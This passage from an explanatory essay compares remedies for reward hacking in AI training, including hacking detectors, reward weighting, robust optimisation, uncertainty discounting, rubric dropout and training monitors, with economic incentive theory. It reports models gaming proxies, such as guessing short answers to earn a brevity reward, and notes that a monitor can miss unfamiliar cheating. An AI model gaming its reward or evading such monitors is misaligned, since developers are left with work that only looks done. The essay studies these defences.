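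The second figure depends on how common hacking is. If a fifth of 1,000 episodes involved hacking, the detectors would catch 163 of the 200 hacks and raise 45 false alarms. If only 1 percent did, equally accurate detectors would catch 8 of the 10 hacks and raise about 56 false alarms, so seven in eight alarms would be wrong. Shihab and colleagues also tried several remedies, which cut hacking by up to 54.6 percent but lowered performance by 9.1 percent. They expect worse results in practice, partly because systems adapt to the detectors.

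### When one reward crowds out another

Adding a criterion can backfire if it is much easier to satisfy than the others. Li and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens. Both goals are reasonable, and some correct answers are that short.

| Training reward | Problems with a correct answer in four attempts | Average length in tokens |
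|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

When the two rewards were combined in a weighted sum, the model stopped solving the problems and guessed instead. A guess always earns the reward for brevity, whereas a careful solution to a hard problem often earns nothing. Li and colleagues studied a simplified setting with two yes-or-no rewards. They proved that training moves towards the behaviour that earns the easier reward under any rule that treats the two alike and gives credit for either one, even if the policy starts out favouring the harder one.

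Giving brevity a smaller weight did not prevent this, because the training method rescales the scores within each group of answers. Suppose all four answers to a hard problem are wrong and only one is short. With a weight of 0.1 on brevity, the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. After rescaling, the short answer gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each, the same as if brevity had counted fully.

In the last row of the table, a wrong answer earns nothing, a long correct answer earns half the reward, and a short correct answer earns all of it. This rule kept most of the accuracy and cut the length by 44 percent. A stricter rule, which rewarded only answers that were short and correct, did as badly as the sum. It gave the model no credit for long correct solutions, which it presumably needed to learn from.

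The developer has to decide which reward comes first. Li and colleagues suggest training briefly on each reward alone and choosing the one that changes the model least, because shortcuts usually involve behaviour that was rare before training. This rule picked correctness in every setting they tried. But a reward that changes the model little can still be a poor proxy, and the rule doesn't fix mistakes in the correctness check.

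### Training for errors in the proxy

A developer who knows that the proxy is imperfect can train a policy to do well under many possible versions of the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, in which the proxy has a correlation r with the true reward under a base policy. They consider every reward that fits this description and train the policy against whichever one would give it the worst result. For any policy that stays within situations the base policy also reaches, this guarantees

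gain in true reward ≥ r × gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy)²)

where χ² again measures how far the policy has moved. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward must have risen by at least 0.8 standard deviations, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' formula guaranteed only 0.5. If χ² is 4, the new guarantee is −0.24, hardly better than the old −0.25. The more exact formula therefore helps most when the policy has not moved far.

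In simulations that included traffic, pandemic controls and insulin doses, Liu and colleagues' method had better worst-case results than a penalty based on Laidlaw and colleagues' formula. This is not very surprising, because they had trained for the worst case. On the true reward, their method was only competitive. A simpler method for language models, which combined several reward models, improved only slightly on the base policy.

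Nobody knows r in advance. If the developer sets it too low, the policy becomes too cautious, because it has to guard against rewards that no sensible principal would have. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried limiting the possible rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration. That version did worse when the true reward included a feature they had left out.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts an action's estimated value when several estimates disagree or when people rate it differently:

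score = estimated value / (1 + λ × uncertainty)

With λ at 2, an action worth 10 with an uncertainty of 0.5 scores 5, so the system chooses an action worth 6 with no uncertainty instead. In a grid world where some squares gave a misleading reward, the system visited those squares 274 times in the last 100 episodes, compared with about 4,290 times under standard training.

Its average measured reward also fell, from 166 to 1.2. Most of this fall was intended, since the traps had supplied most of the reward. But reaching the real goal earned a reward of 10, and the average doesn't show how often the system reached it. The ratings came from simulated people. The method also assumes that disagreement shows where the reward is wrong, so it can't discount a mistake that all the raters share.

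### Keeping the weights secret

Teachers keep exam questions secret so that students will study the whole syllabus. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham recommended the same approach for civil service tests. Publishing a formula makes it easier to game. The magazine *U.S. News* publishes its formula for ranking law schools, and some schools raised their scores by admitting fewer full-time students and creating jobs for their graduates.

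Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when the benefits of secrecy outweigh its drawbacks. In their model, the principal wants effort on two tasks, and only the agent knows which one is easier for them. A principal who announces a linear payment rule can never get both types of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. If the principal instead tosses a coin after the work is done to decide which task pays more, a risk-averse agent will do some of both as insurance.

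Suppose an agent has 10 hours to divide between two tasks and finds an hour on the easier one 0.4 less costly. If both tasks pay 1 an hour, the agent spends all 10 hours on the easier one. If a coin toss instead decides which task pays 2 an hour and which pays nothing, average pay is still 10 however the agent divides the time. As before, the cost of risk in the table is half the agent's risk aversion times the variance of pay.

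| Risk aversion | Hours on easier task | Hours on harder task | Pay | Cost of risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 4 | 12 or 8 | 0.2 |
| 0.04 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 15 or 5 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 0 | 20 or 0 | 1.0 |

The principal has to pay the agent for bearing risk. Secrecy works best in the first row, where the agent dislikes risk most and so divides time more evenly between the tasks and bears less risk. In the last row, the principal pays for the most risk and gets no work on the harder task.

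Ederer and colleagues proved that some open contract is always better than a secret one if the agent has no private information or too little aversion to risk, or if the principal has little need for both tasks. Secrecy is better when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task. The theory explains why organisations might keep their formulas vague, but it does not show how much gaming this prevents.

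Yang and colleagues tried something similar in training. Their method, rubric dropout, removes a random 30 or 50 percent of the judge's criteria at each step, so that the model cannot rely on any one of them. The judge scores all answers to the same question on the same criteria, and the method needs no extra grading.

With the largest policy, dropout raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 percent on science questions. The gain on medical questions was 2 points. Peak scores hardly changed, so dropout mainly reduced the later decline. The science score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout.

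Ederer and colleagues' explanation cannot account for this, because ordinary reinforcement learning is risk-neutral. Randomly removing criteria leaves the average direction of training essentially unchanged. Yang and colleagues suggest that the removal adds noise to the learning signal, especially for answers whose advantage depends on one criterion, but they treat this as an intuition rather than an established mechanism.

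Near-duplicate criteria weaken rubric dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50 percent chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Removing them as a group avoids this problem and raised scores further. But in Li and colleagues' experiments with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, rubric dropout did not stop the easy rewards from dominating.

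### Dividing the work

If one person's measured task crowds out the rest of the job, the principal can give the tasks to different people. A factory worker on piece rates may neglect the machines, but a salaried mechanic who only maintains them has no output bonus to gain by neglecting them. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a general version of this for two identical workers. The principal should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to the other, with weaker incentives and less demanding work. Each task should belong to one worker, because sharing it would make both workers' pay depend on random errors in measuring it.

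The principal often cannot separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of speed and quality, since the worker who decides how fast to make a product also decides how carefully to make it. They also note that their model ignores other reasons for grouping tasks, such as comparing workers who face the same luck.

The principal can also forbid the competing activity. Suppose an hour of work for a firm is worth 10, and an employee can spend t hours on private business worth 12t − t². The employee keeps doing private business until another hour of it is worth no more than an hour's commission.

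| Commission on the firm's work | Hours of private business | Value of private business | Value of the firm's work in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 35 | 50 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 15.75 | 15 |

The firm should forbid private business in the first case and allow it in the second. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why a salesperson on commission often has more freedom than a clerk on a fixed wage. Bureaucratic rules may be a reasonable response to work that nobody can measure well. But the ban also stops the first hour of private business, which was worth more than an hour of the firm's work.

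Developers use the same remedy when they remove loopholes from a training or test environment, as Thaman did. As with a ban on private business, they have to know about a loophole before they can close it.

Giving the agent ownership of the asset gives it a reason to protect the asset's value, much as a longer lease gives a revenue farmer a reason to protect the tax base. Ownership does not encourage work that benefits only the principal. An independent sales agent will look after customers who might buy again, but has little reason to promote a manufacturer's new product that takes a long time to sell. In the electronics industry, firms employed their own sales staff more often when such work was important.

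### Choosing different agents

Someone who already cares about the objective needs less incentive to pursue it and has less reason to game the measure. In economic models of charities and public services, organisations therefore look for workers who share their mission. Some will also accept lower pay, as Scott Stern found among corporate scientists who wanted to do fundamental research. But it is hard to tell who shares the objective, since anyone who wants the job can claim to.

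Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argue that a firm should sometimes choose a manager who disagrees with it. Suppose a chief executive divides a budget between production, whose results the firm measures well, and pollution control, whose results it measures badly. The executive knows more than the firm about which investments will work, so the firm wants pay to depend on results. It pays b₁ for measured results in production and b₂ for those in pollution control. In their model,

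average share for production = manager's preferred share + (b₁ − b₂)/c

where c is how strongly the manager dislikes departing from the preferred share. If b₁ is 0.8, b₂ is 0.2 and c is 2, pay pushes the manager 30 percentage points towards production. A firm that wants an even split would get 80 percent for production from a manager who agreed with it. It would get the even split from a manager who personally preferred to spend only 20 percent on production.

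The firm could also correct the balance by paying more for pollution control, but this would encourage gaming because the measure is poor. Paying less for production would waste the manager's knowledge. Hiring a manager with the opposite bias lets the firm keep the strong incentive for production, where it works. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that an aligned manager is better if the measures are useless or perfect, or if the manager knows nothing that the firm doesn't.

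The model offers one explanation for why some companies that commit to environmental goals base little of their executives' pay on them. Others have called this window dressing, and the pay contracts alone cannot show which explanation is right. The arrangement would need to change if measurement improved. If the firm learned to measure pollution control well and paid 0.8 for both tasks, the same manager would spend only 20 percent on production.

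For AI, the closest equivalent to hiring someone who shares the objective is a system that tries to infer it. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a person's reward function from their behaviour. But many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. A driver who always takes the coast road may like the view or want to avoid a toll. In an assistance game, the system starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns by working with them. Singha notes that this requires strong assumptions about how rational people are. A system that assumes people always choose well could mistake their errors for preferences.

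Developers can also keep the proxy but revise it as the system learns, for example by asking people to compare the system's latest answers and retraining the reward model. Liu and colleagues' worst-case rewards can help by showing which features the current policy is most likely to exploit. Medicare also revised its payment formula, which reduced the extra coding but didn't end it. Revision usually comes after some of the damage, since somebody has to notice the gaming first.

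A developer can also keep a flawed reward but change what the system learns from it, as Anthropic did by telling a model that it was allowed to cheat.

### Comparing the costs

The support staff who could split complaints into several tickets offer a rough comparison. The best possible surplus in that example was 0.5, and paying 1 per ticket produced −1.5. Suppose the company tries one of four remedies:

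- It cuts the rate to 0.2.
- It audits one ticket in ten and fines staff ten times the piece rate for each split ticket it finds.
- It has a separate clerk open all the tickets.
- It hires staff who value solving a problem half as much as the company does.

The surpluses below leave out the cost of the remedy itself and any satisfaction that the staff get from solving problems.

| Remedy | Rate per ticket | Surplus if it works | How it might fail | Surplus if it fails |
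|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower rate | 0.2 | 0.1 | Staff learn to create 10 tickets per unit of splitting, not 2 | −1.8 |
| Audit | 1 | 0.5 | Auditors cannot recognise split tickets | −1.5 |
| Separate clerk | 1 | 0.5 | The clerk opens any ticket the staff ask for | −1.5 |
| Staff who care | 0.1 | 0.4 | They do not really care | 0.075 |

The lower rate needs no inspectors, but it gives up most of the possible surplus, and the company must still know how well staff can split complaints. The audit and the clerk could preserve all of the surplus, and the company would gain from either if it cost less than 0.4. Both rely on someone being able to tell a real complaint from one created by splitting. Hiring staff who care does well here even when it fails to find them, because the company had already lowered the rate, believing they needed less incentive.

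These remedies also work together. If the auditors recognise only half of the split tickets, a rate of 1 gives a surplus of zero, which is worse than the lower rate with no audit. Lowering the rate to 0.5 with the same auditors raises the surplus to 0.25.

A remedy can add very little computing time to training. The main monitor in *HACKTRACE* added 0.1 seconds to a training step of about 107 seconds. But somebody first had to supply labelled examples of cheating to train it, and a monitor may miss cheating that does not resemble those examples.
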